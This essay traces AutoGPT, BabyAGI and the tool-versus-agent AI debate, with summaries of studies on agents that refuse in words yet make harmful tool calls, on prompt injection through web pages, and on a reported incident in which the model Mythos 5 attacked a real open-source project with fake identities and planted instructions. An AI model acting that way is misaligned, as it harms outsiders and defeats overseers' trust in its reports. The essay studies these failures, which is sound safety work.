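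In continuous mode nobody reads the answers as they arrive, so a worrying reply alerts no one. A late refusal may not help much either. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentHarm* that agents sometimes refused only after using several tools. But they also point out that an agent that stops halfway through a long task leaves the job unfinished, while a chatbot that stops partway through an answer may already have given away the dangerous information.

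### Refusals in chat and in agents

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the first large test of how well models refuse harmful tasks as agents. They wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expanded them into 440 variants. The scaffold was a simple loop, and each task required two to eight tools. The tools were imitations that returned prepared results, so no real harm could follow.

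Many models went along without any trick to get around their training. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks and GPT-4o mini 22%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. The researchers then rewrote 76 of the tasks as similar requests that needed only a written answer, leaving out self-harm, terrorism and violence. All four models in this comparison refused more often in chat:

| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
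|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The Claude models' results each differ by only a few tasks, but GPT-4o's difference is hard to explain by chance. Asking a model to write about a crime is also different from asking it to carry one out, however closely the researchers matched the requests. If anything, a model should refuse to carry out the crime more often.

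The gap between chat and agent refusal rates grew for some models when the researchers added a standard jailbreak prompt. With that prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 29.5% of the agent tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused more often as an agent than in chat.

The scaffold's wording could also make a model refuse more often. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to reason about its actions before taking them, its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7%. With an explicit instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests, the rate reached 82.6%. AutoGPT's template also put reasoning before the command, which may have made its model a little more likely to refuse. But the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was not among the models tested.

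In a 2026 study, Cartagena and Teixeira asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to misuse tools in settings such as finance and medicine. They counted the cases in which a model made the forbidden tool call even though it refused the request in its final answer. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it issued commands to retrieve and export the protected data.

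All six models did this at least some of the time. It happened 219 times even when the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, or in roughly 5% of the harmful requests sent with that prompt. Code that blocked the forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a similar split in open-weight models. Of the harmful tool calls they made, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal in the same reply. A person reading such a reply in a chat window would think the model had declined, but a scaffold like AutoGPT's would still run the command.

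Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how many chat refusals failed to carry over. They gave five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools, took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and counted how many led to an unsafe call when it had tools:

```
failure rate = (refused in chat AND unsafe call with tools)
               / (refused in chat)
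```

Models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate. It refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but more because it rarely used tools than because it used them safely. It made a call on just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

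Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Researchers had already found that a refusal often depends on a particular pattern of activity in the network, which they can measure and adjust. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. But restoring the pattern prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model use no tool. The pattern therefore explains part of the failure, and the prompts explain some of it too, because the versions with tools named the tools to use, which the chat versions could not do.

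A model may detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when tools were available, models still carried plenty of information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to a refusal less reliably. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it.

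Stronger models often lose only a modest part of their safeguards when they are given tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Tools raised the average rate of failures to refuse from 22.1% to 26.3% in proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% in open-weight ones. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. It still refused most of the time, but an attacker who can run a loop many times may need only one failure.

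Better training can narrow the gap. In a small trial in *Before Retrieval Begins*, extra training on written refusals, with no tool calls in it, also reduced harmful tool calls in some models but did not work cleanly in others. Developers therefore have to test an agent's actions, since a good record in chat is only weak evidence that it will refuse harmful ones.

### Text from strangers

Refusal training mainly addresses harm that the user asks for. AutoGPT added another source of danger because it read web pages, which anyone can write. Prompt injection is text placed in a web page or file that a model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, where the user's request may be innocent, from the misuse they tested, where the user is malicious.

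The programmer Simon Willison, who had named prompt injection in 2022, warned about it in an April 2023 essay, when AutoGPT was at its most popular. He argued that it had been mostly a curiosity while models only wrote text, and became a serious vulnerability once developers let them run searches, call other programs and execute code. One of his examples was an assistant with access to its owner's email. A stranger could send the owner a message with instructions to forward other messages, and the assistant might follow them. Willison knew of no complete solution. He suggested that assistants show users important actions, such as sending an email, before taking them, but he thought a clever attacker could still fool some users.

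Refusals are a poor defence against prompt injection because the injected instruction often looks ordinary. Forwarding an email, for example, is fine if the user wants it. To refuse correctly, the model has to work out who wrote the instruction. GPT-4 had no reliable way to do that because the user's goals, the scaffold's standard text and the contents of web pages all reached it as text in a prompt.

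Hostile instructions from strangers were less of a risk to ChatGPT users in early 2023, since a stranger's text usually got into the conversation only if the user pasted it in. AutoGPT fetched such text automatically. It also stored the results of its commands and retrieved them in later cycles, so a hostile instruction that was kept in the summary of a web page could return long after the program had left the page.

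In mid-2023 the security firm Positive Security showed that a harmless request to summarise a web page could end with AutoGPT running code that the page's author had chosen. By default, a person had to approve the action, but the program's display could mislead them about what they were approving. The researchers also found flaws in the isolation meant to protect the rest of the computer in some versions. These were ordinary programming mistakes that the developers could fix. Fixing them can limit the damage from prompt injection, but it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing the user's instructions from text planted in a web page.

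The approval step was a weaker safeguard than it looked. Users had to understand a command to know whether to press "n", and text from the web page partly determined what they saw on the screen.

Prompt injection remains a problem for agents in 2026, and they now read far more text from strangers, including other agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered within weeks of its launch. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test wrote its own prompt injections.

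### Mythos 5's attack on a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left the agents' internet access on. It also turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5.

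In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and it planted instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to follow. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had no malicious request to refuse, because its goal was legitimate and the harm lay in how it chose to reach it. ChaosGPT, by contrast, had been given a monstrous goal but took fairly harmless steps towards it. AISI acknowledged that its set-up contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. Other agents broke the rules despite having correct instructions.

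In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines the part the model's training played. Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tests whether the model had good reason to think so. If so, the attack could be excused as a mistake about the facts.

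The researchers replayed the run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. At that point, the model was working from a written summary of its earlier steps, because long runs do not fit into a single prompt. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

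After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking when it continued the task. With all 16 additions, it attacked or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. Adding a further section that said not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on which question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

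One likely reason is that the task never raised the question of harm. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A scaffold could have the model check for harm before every risky action and stop if it found any. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated as a run went on, without new evidence, so this check would get weaker when the agent had done the most work on its plan.

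Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. It inferred that the maintainer was fake because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was bad, but had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

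The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its command results were fabricated.

When Mythos 5 held back from attacking, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Its limited abilities were still preventing some of the attacks that people had expected the safeguards to prevent. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less, and more often wrote that the attack was out of bounds or harmful. They also recognised much more often that they might be being tested, so their lower attack rates may not hold when the work does not look like a test.

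## How did the people who built and supplied the agents respond?

The developers of AutoGPT and BabyAGI warned people about the risks but let each user decide how closely to supervise the program. OpenAI limited what its models could do inside ChatGPT and kept selling API access to developers who could connect GPT-4 to almost anything. Keeping GPT-4 a tool would have required a person to decide on every action it led to, which several of these people recommended but none insisted on.

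### Nakajima's paper and his code

In a late 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, recalled noticing that people in HustleGPT only did what ChatGPT told them. He asked himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" and gave himself a weekend to try.

More than half of the paper Nakajima published with the prototype, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, is about what could go wrong. GPT-4 wrote the text, so it is hard to know how much of this Nakajima had considered himself, but he chose to publish it. The everyday risks include leaks of private data, biased or harmful output, and mistakes about which task matters most. A section on worst cases describes the AI that turns everything into paperclips and a variant,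 the "Squiggle Maximizer", that fills the universe with tiny paperclip-shaped squiggles. The paper describes a milder version of this danger for Nakajima's own program, which might fixate on one task and lose money or use up resources.

The paper suggests a safety agent that checks the program's input and output against ethical guidelines, limits on the tasks the program may create, and constant monitoring. It doesn't suggest having a person approve actions beforehand. Nor does it explain how the safety agent would work, but the agent would presumably have been one more prompt to GPT-4, plus code to discard whatever it rejected. That might have stopped blatantly harmful tasks, but GPT-4 would have been checking its own work, with a good chance of missing the same things twice.

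Nakajima left the safety agent for later. The script he released five days after the prototype had prompts for executing, creating and reordering tasks, but none for safety. Warnings published less than a week earlier had been about the end of humanity, but the warning in the script's README, which survives in a copy of *babyagi*, was that running the script continuously could lead to high API usage.

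The smaller warning suited a script that could only write text. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of such programs, though he could easily imagine agents that would be difficult to control. But by Nakajima's account, small teams of better programmers had built dozens of more powerful projects on the script by the end of the following week. He had "fueled the fire" himself once he noticed it was going viral.

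The attention also brought Nakajima into the argument about AI risk. Yudkowsky shared Nakajima's paperclip trial and, according to Nakajima, remarked that an agent that began with safety protocols was doing better than most big AI companies. People who feared AI and people who wanted to speed up its development then sent Nakajima opposite messages.

Nakajima used BabyAGI more cautiously than his original question suggested. Before a call with a large company, he had an agent research each of its business units and suggest three uses of language models for each one. For a company with seven units, the agent produced 21 ideas, and he chose three to five to discuss. He advised other people to begin with work they wished they had time for, and to leave critical tasks to the people already doing them well. The loop ran unsupervised, but a person read the output and decided what to do with it.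 BabyAGI was then a tool in the ordinary sense, but only because of Nakajima's habits, which the code did not require.

### AutoGPT's warnings and settings

Richards and his contributors built more of their precautions into the code. AutoGPT asked for approval before each command unless the user chose continuous mode, which the user guide marks with a skull and a warning sign. The guide, written for a later version, also describes limits that apply even in continuous mode. An agent can read and write files only in its own folder unless the user changes a setting, and users can disable particular commands, such as those that run Python code.

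These defaults probably prevented some accidents, because many people never change a program's settings. But they could not keep GPT-4 a tool if a user wanted it to be something else. Anyone who can download an open-source program can edit it, so users could have removed even a compulsory approval step by deleting a few lines of code. Richards could have prevented that only by not publishing the program.

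In the mid-April README, the developers called AutoGPT "just an experiment" and asked anyone who found that it worked well in a complex, real business to share the results. They also included a disclaimer under which users accepted all the risks and agreed to protect the developers from legal claims. One sentence would suit a tool, since it makes users responsible for decisions based on "the information provided by Auto-GPT". Two paragraphs later, the developers warn that the program may itself take actions that do not meet legal requirements, and they make users responsible for preventing that too. Users who approve each command have a chance to prevent such actions, but in continuous mode they may learn of an action only after it has happened.

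That spring a programmer who had been writing about how self-spreading programs based on language models might work submitted a "kill switch" for AutoGPT as a pull request, a change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Another commenter liked the idea but pointed out that a more capable agent might notice the switch and remove it. Any agents it had started would also need switches, triggered by the one in the original agent. The proposal seems to have had little effect. The later user guide lists no kill switch and tells users to press Ctrl+C. That was enough for the agents of 2023, because they ran on the user's own computer and could not set up copies elsewhere.

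By October the team was speaking about safety in public. In a conference talk, *The Future of Work*, Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) described two ways an agent could cause harm. One was prompt injection. The other, which Silen Naihin called "innocently malicious", required no attacker. He cited a user's report that Open Interpreter, another open-source agent, had deleted the JSON files across a whole laptop when asked to delete those in one folder.

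Naihin nevertheless argued that agents able to do everything a person does will need root access, or unrestricted control of a computer. This is hard to reconcile with AutoGPT's default of confining each agent to a single folder, which would have contained the kind of accident he had just described. The team said it was working on safety research and a paper but presented no solution.

Naihin also said that commercial use required 100% reliability and that 99% was not enough, because one wrongly sent email could lose a contract. If an agent gets each email right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in a hundred emails is about 63%. The success rate of agents in the team's benchmark was far lower. It rose from about 35% to 55% during August, though Naihin called these results noisy and unfit for a research paper. Before the benchmark, the team had been receiving a proposed change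 every two hours and had no clear way to tell whether it made AutoGPT better or worse.

Richards worried more about who would control such agents than about the agents themselves. In OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), he said he had known at once that the technology might do great good or great harm, depending on who could use it. He expected a large company to keep it private and use it to automate expensive jobs, so he gave it to everybody. This is a reasonable argument about inequality, but open release makes it harder to control how people use the program, and it gave the person who created ChaosGPT the same access as everyone else.

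Richards said in the same interview that AutoGPT acts with the user's "express authorisation", which was true of the default setting but not of continuous mode. He also described it as turning the computer into "a tool that works for you". Karnofsky used "tool" for software that left the action to a person, whereas Richards applied the word to a program whose appeal was that it acted. He called AI that could "do things" the holy grail.

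### Users and rival developers

Many of the first requests were commercial. Kahn reported that people had used the programs to look for sales prospects, research products, prepare podcasts, and write and debug software. Other users were testing the programs' limits or joking. One visitor to the voice chat on AutoGPT's Discord server, where people streamed their first attempts around the clock, found that the most common trial goal was to make paperclips.

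There seem to be no figures on how many users turned off the approval step. In *Known use cases of continuous mode*, from Packt's guide to AutoGPT, the author prefers to run the program continuously, as a personal assistant that reports back or asks only when it needs input. This is one enthusiast's preference, but it is understandable, since a user who must approve every search saves little time by delegating the job.

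Daniel Jeffries of the AI Infrastructure Alliance told VentureBeat that AutoGPT's reasoning failed 15 to 30% of the time, though he gave no source for the figure. If he was right and meant individual steps, users would have had an error to catch about every three to seven steps, which would have made approval worth the trouble. Jim Fan, an Nvidia scientist who worked on the Minecraft agent Voyager, warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked". People who judged AutoGPT by those videos would have had too little reason to keep checking its work.

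Adam Watkins, one of AgentGPT's founders, said they would later add guardrails as the agent got access to other services, log everything it did, and let users confirm an action before it took place. In April there was little to confirm, because AgentGPT could not yet browse the web. The founders planned to add browsing within a week or two, and eventually to connect it to Slack, email and Facebook. The approval plan was sound, but the founders had poor conditions for careful safety work. They had day jobs and were sleeping a couple of hours a night while keeping a suddenly popular service running.

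HyperWrite, a start-up that sold an AI writing assistant, had just shown an experimental agent that could use websites much as a person does. Its chief executive, Matt Shumer, said the team was "taking our time to do this the right way". He did not say what the right way was, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

### OpenAI as the supplier

On 23 March 2023, a week after Richards opened his repository and a week before his demonstration, OpenAI announced add-ons that let ChatGPT use services such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI explained that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that following any instructions in that text takes "another process", a role that AutoGPT filled.

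OpenAI placed real restrictions on the plugins:

- The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so it could not place an order. OpenAI noted that this reduced the risks without removing them.
- Code ran in an isolated environment with no internet access and a limit on resources.
- Other companies' plugins were supposed to perform "safe, constrained actions" at the user's explicit request.
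- Only a small group from a waitlist got access at first.

OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, carry out prompt injection and get around safety restrictions. The company said it used these findings to decide on the safeguards and the slow release. This response came closest to keeping the model a tool, because OpenAI ran both the model and the scaffold and could enforce its rules on users.

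But the rules covered only ChatGPT, and a developer with an API key could write a browser that did submit forms. OpenAI said in the announcement that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas, linked to several of them, and raised no objection.

Critics thought even the restricted version went too far. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* argued that plugins would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world. It also reported that Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, and through it to more than 5,000 apps, about a week after OpenAI's announcement. The newsletter attributed this to competition, which is plausible, but Anthropic may already have been working on the connection, since a week is a short time.

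Some of the experts OpenAI had paid to test GPT-4 were uneasy. José Hernández-Orallo told the Financial Times (2023) that the system was "frozen" and had no memory, but asked what would happen "if we give it access to the internet". OpenAI answered that it had tested plugins before launch. AutoGPT had already been giving GPT-4 a memory and internet access for two weeks when the article appeared on 14 April.

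OpenAI seems to have made no public statement about AutoGPT or BabyAGI in spring 2023. The closest was Karpathy's tweet praising the programs, but he was speaking for himself. He also attributed their tendency to "go off the rails" to the limited amount of text the model can take in, treating the loops as an engineering problem.

OpenAI did not cut the loops off either. Outside researchers were still running AutoGPT on GPT-4 in June and November. OpenAI could probably have blocked unmodified copies, because AutoGPT's standard prompt was easy to recognise, but users could have reworded the prompt in minutes. OpenAI also earned money from every call. It did let users set spending limits, which AutoGPT's developers urged them to do. OpenAI enforced these limits from outside the scaffold, so unlike the approval step, they could not be switched off by continuous mode or an edited copy of the code.

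### OpenAI's paper on agents

OpenAI addressed agents in general in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that there is "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4. They treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the harder the goals it can achieve, the more complex the surroundings it can work in, the better it adapts to surprises, and the more reliably it works with little supervision. Additions such as web browsing and running code make a language model more agentic. In these terms, Altman's remark to the Senate that GPT-4 was a tool described one way of using the model, which a developer could change by adding code.

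The paper contains an example of an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys its user an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A more reliable model would have prevented this, but so would an approval step in the software, a user who did not let the agent spend money, or an airline that asked for a person's consent. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for the companies and people involved:

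- checking that an agent is suitable for the task
- limiting its actions and requiring approval
- choosing safe default behaviour
- making its activity understandable to people
- monitoring it automatically
- making its actions traceable to someone
- making sure that people can interrupt it

In April 2023, AutoGPT had rough versions of several measures that OpenAI later proposed. It asked for approval by default, displayed the model's stated reasoning, and stopped when the user pressed Ctrl+C. It had no automatic monitoring, and its developers did not test whether it suited a task before a user tried it. OpenAI's proposals were more complete, but the company offered them as a starting point for discussion and said that AI developers could not settle the open questions alone.

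### From experiments to products

Both projects became more ambitious as agents. At the October 2023 conference, Richards and colleagues announced a $12 million investment from Redpoint Ventures, which they had chosen partly for its commitment to open source. They were already building tools for other developers, including a template for new agents and an interface for testing and improving them. The tools connected through a shared protocol, which Naihin credited to the AI Engineer Foundation. The team concentrated on agents that write code, which they considered a step toward AGI.

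Nakajima talked to investors about turning BabyAGI into a company but decided against it because he did not want to run a start-up and a venture fund at the same time. He preferred to invest in companies other people were founding. He also disliked reviewing contributors' code and did not always understand it, so he kept modifying his own version and named the results after animals. BabyFoxAGI had a chat interface and could run several tasks at once. By the time of Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, he had released seven further versions. BabyAGI had begun by removing the person who carried out the model's instructions, and he had since automated part of the programmer's job too, with a coding agent called Ditto and BabyAGI 2o, an agent that builds itself.

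AutoGPT's original program is now called AutoGPT Classic, and Significant Gravitas's main product is a platform for building agents. According to the company's page on Richards, it introduced "Agent Blocks" for combining specialised agents into workflows in November 2024 and joined a GitHub programme to improve open-source security in August 2025. The person who builds a workflow can fix some of the steps beforehand, which can leave less to the model than an open-ended goal does. Even so, the platform is meant to let agents work without someone approving each step. The company advertises "continuous AI agents" in its README, while the user guide for the classic program, still online in November 2026, advises against continuous mode.

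## Did the episode refute the case for tool AI?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI weakened the case for tool AI most as a forecast. Karnofsky had expected people not to connect software to something that acts until they were very confident that it was safe, but in 2023 hobbyists made that connection with GPT-4 within days. Someone can give up that forecast and still think that developers could build a powerful AI that only informs people, or that governments should require them to. Some writers in 2023 thought the episode had ended those hopes too. Others denied that AutoGPT was the sort of agent anyone needed to fear.

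### Gwern's two arguments

The fullest argument that tool AIs will become agents predates GPT-4. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay with later revisions, Gwern argued that AIs that act for themselves will be more intelligent than AIs that only advise, and will outcompete them in the market.

The market argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. The more a programmer speeds up one step of a process, the more the remaining slow steps determine the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

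AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command by pressing "y". A call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds in April 2023. If the user took another ten to read and approve each command, removing the approval step would have made the program twice as fast. With a model that answers in one second, removing it would make the program eleven times as fast. Approval therefore slows the program by a larger factor as models get faster, even if the user spends the same time on each command.

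The person may also contribute less. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, wins from about 2007 increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

Karnofsky's favourite example of a safe tool was Google Maps. Gwern answers that people really want to arrive without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route.

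Gwern expects people to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, but allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption. In spring 2023 agents were considerably worse, yet hundreds of thousands of people tried one. This suggests curiosity more than competition, because hardly anyone was gaining an edge from AutoGPT. The competitive pressure Gwern described is easier to find in 2026, when companies sell agents that can do days of programming work.

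Gwern's argument about intelligence is bolder. An agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem, and better wherever acting helps. Acting here includes choosing which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that can stop early, for example, often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs.

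Gwern's proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. GPT-4 had no such training, and putting it in AutoGPT's loop barely raised its GAIA score. The large gains came after developers began training models on the outcomes of the models' own attempts, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

### Mowshowitz and the agent overhang

In *On AutoGPT*, published in April 2023, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz described a Plan A in which people keep AIs from being agents. He doubted that this was technically feasible, and pointed out that even if it were, the plan would fail if people deliberately wrapped the AIs in code to make them agents. "We've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that," he wrote, and he thought people had shown little willingness to refrain.

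A commenter objected that the only evidence for this was AutoGPT itself. Nobody had seriously asked people not to build such programs. Safety researchers had long thought the idea sketchy but had resisted it only half-heartedly. People working on AI governance were not calling for a ban on such programs or for OpenAI to withdraw its plugins.

The commenter was right that the episode doesn't show a prohibition would fail, because nobody had prohibited these agents. But it does show that voluntary restraint would have worked only if appeals to good sense had persuaded everyone with an API key. Any of them could have written the first loop, and once one person published the code, everybody else could use it.

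The following month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that banning powerful AIs with autonomy and agency would be a good start, but he suggested applying the ban to systems with abilities beyond GPT-4's. Such a ban might have missed AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4, and Richards and Nakajima could have continued their work.

Mowshowitz's Plan B was to let people build weak agents straight away. He wanted to avoid an "agent overhang", in which models get much more capable before anyone has turned them into agents. If everybody used models only as tools for ten years and then somebody published an agent loop, the first popular agent would run on a model ten years more advanced than GPT-4. If people started building agents immediately, agents would become dangerous gradually, and small accidents would serve as warnings.

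This argument assumes that people will build agents sooner or later and that they will act on the warnings. The second assumption is shakier. The 2023 agents did teach people some useful things, such as how easily a web page can hijack a program that reads it. But their failures also made them look harmless. The excitement also drew programmers and investors into building better agents, which used up some of the time the warnings were supposed to provide.

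AutoGPT also left much of GPT-4's ability as an agent unused. Better scaffolds, such as Voyager and FRIDAY, got far more out of the same model.

Mowshowitz recognised that people can explain away a warning once it happens, so he asked whether anyone would commit in advance to being worried by a particular event. His example was an agent that could legally make a profit by itself, without severe limits on scale. He asked how far that would be from an agent that reinvests its gains and goes on to seek resources and power.

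He also published a list of predictions, most of which he expected to look silly by the end of May. He correctly predicted that AutoGPT and its imitators would stay severely limited in the short term, that prompt injection would become a major problem, and that pressure would grow to give agents more authority. But he was too pessimistic about 2023 itself. He expected that by the end of the year somebody would have released agents on the internet with no way for people to shut them down, but METR tested GPT-4 agents that December and found them far from able to keep themselves running.

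### Constantin's doubt about the word "agent"

Sarah Constantin, another writer on AI, accepted more of the case for alarm than most sceptics. In *Why I am not an AI doomer*, she agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI with goals would threaten humanity's existence and that people probably could not stop it. She denied that programs like AutoGPT were close to being such an AI, and did not expect one in the 2020s or, probably, the 2030s.

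In her view, agency requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions. That takes a model of cause and effect, not just knowledge of which things tend to occur together. Agency also requires a goal that survives a change of ontology, the set of concepts an AI uses to describe the world. As an example, she said that a chess engine trained on one format for recording games generally can't transfer its knowledge to another. A person who wants to win at chess still wants to win when the board looks different.

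One reader replied that a programmer can connect the engine to a vision network and have it play from pictures of the board. Another pointed out that this makes two AIs with code translating between them, and the engine itself has learned nothing. A third thought agency works this way too. He compared the combined system to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook. He argued that the room as a whole is an agent, even though the operator and the book are not. On this view, Constantin could be right about GPT-4 alone but wrong about GPT-4 with a scaffold.

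Mowshowitz also thought that code around the model could supply much of what she found missing. He conceded that AutoGPT's lack of robust goals was perhaps a fatal weakness, but he expected that years of tinkering would give such programs goals about as robust as a person's. He was most confident in rejecting her claim that there was little money in solving these problems.

Constantin's description fit AutoGPT, which lost track of its plans and reported successes that had not happened. Her timetable has proved less accurate. By 2026 agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, which requires keeping a goal through many errors and changes of plan. Finishing such a task doesn't prove that an agent would keep its goal if its basic concepts changed. But Constantin had also written that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals "coherently and persistently",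 and developers have since built them.

A loop can also matter without being an agent in her sense. Mowshowitz took from her essay the idea that people spend much of their time following familiar routines without really thinking. He concluded that a program that could only follow routines could still be very valuable. It could also be harmful, since a good deal of fraud is routine work.

### Goals in plain English

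If people are going to turn tools into agents, the kind of agent matters. Some writers found AutoGPT an encouraging kind, because its goals, plans and reasons were all written in sentences a person could read.

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, published in April 2023, AI alignment researcher Seth Herd listed ten reasons why such programs would change his field. He said his head was "spinning" as he wrote it. He expected an internet full of bots within a year, and reading ChaosGPT's plans gave him his first visceral fear that AI would destroy humanity. He thought anyone would be able to run an agent, good or bad, and that preventing disaster might ultimately require global monitoring strong enough to break all encryption.

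But he also thought that parts of alignment might be much easier than his colleagues had assumed. A user could give the agent its goals in English, including goals about not hurting people, and read how it reasoned about them. He still thought the agent could misinterpret a goal or lose it among its subgoals, and that an agent that kept learning could drift away from what its user had asked for.

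In a later review of the post, Herd wrote that progress had been slower than he expected, partly because models needed special training before step-by-step reasoning helped them much. He still thought agents built on language models were likely to be the first transformative and dangerous AGIs. By then he thought their biggest advantage was that the models are trained to follow instructions as people intend.

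The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the optimistic case in more detail, with AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Voyager among their examples. They started from a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where a developer has to turn a goal into a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. A user of a language agent can write that the red brick should go on top of the blue one, and GPT-4 can identify flipping the brick as a bad way to stack it.

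They then estimated how much such agents reduce the risk that people lose control of an AGI with disastrous results. They took four probabilities from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and lowered the first three. Multiplying each column gives the overall risk once AGI exists:

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
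| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGIs seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the effect as a roughly tenfold reduction. Their two examples give reductions of about two hundredfold and fivefold, and neither is based on a measurement. The table shows what follows if they are right about language agents, but it is not evidence that they are.

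One of their premises was already false of AutoGPT. They argued that the model inside a language agent would find it very hard to pursue secret goals, partly because nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent's actions. AutoGPT's standard prompt gave GPT-4 this information on every cycle by listing commands and stating that it had internet access.

Later training methods weakened another premise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared language agents with AIs that learn from rewards, and GPT-4 did not learn while it ran in a loop. Developers have since trained language models with rewards too. Such a model may understand what "stack the bricks" means and still have learned to satisfy whatever checks its work instead.

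Readable reasoning has still been useful, for example when AISI investigated Mythos 5's attack. But a supervisor who trusted what Mythos 5 wrote about its target would have let the attack continue.

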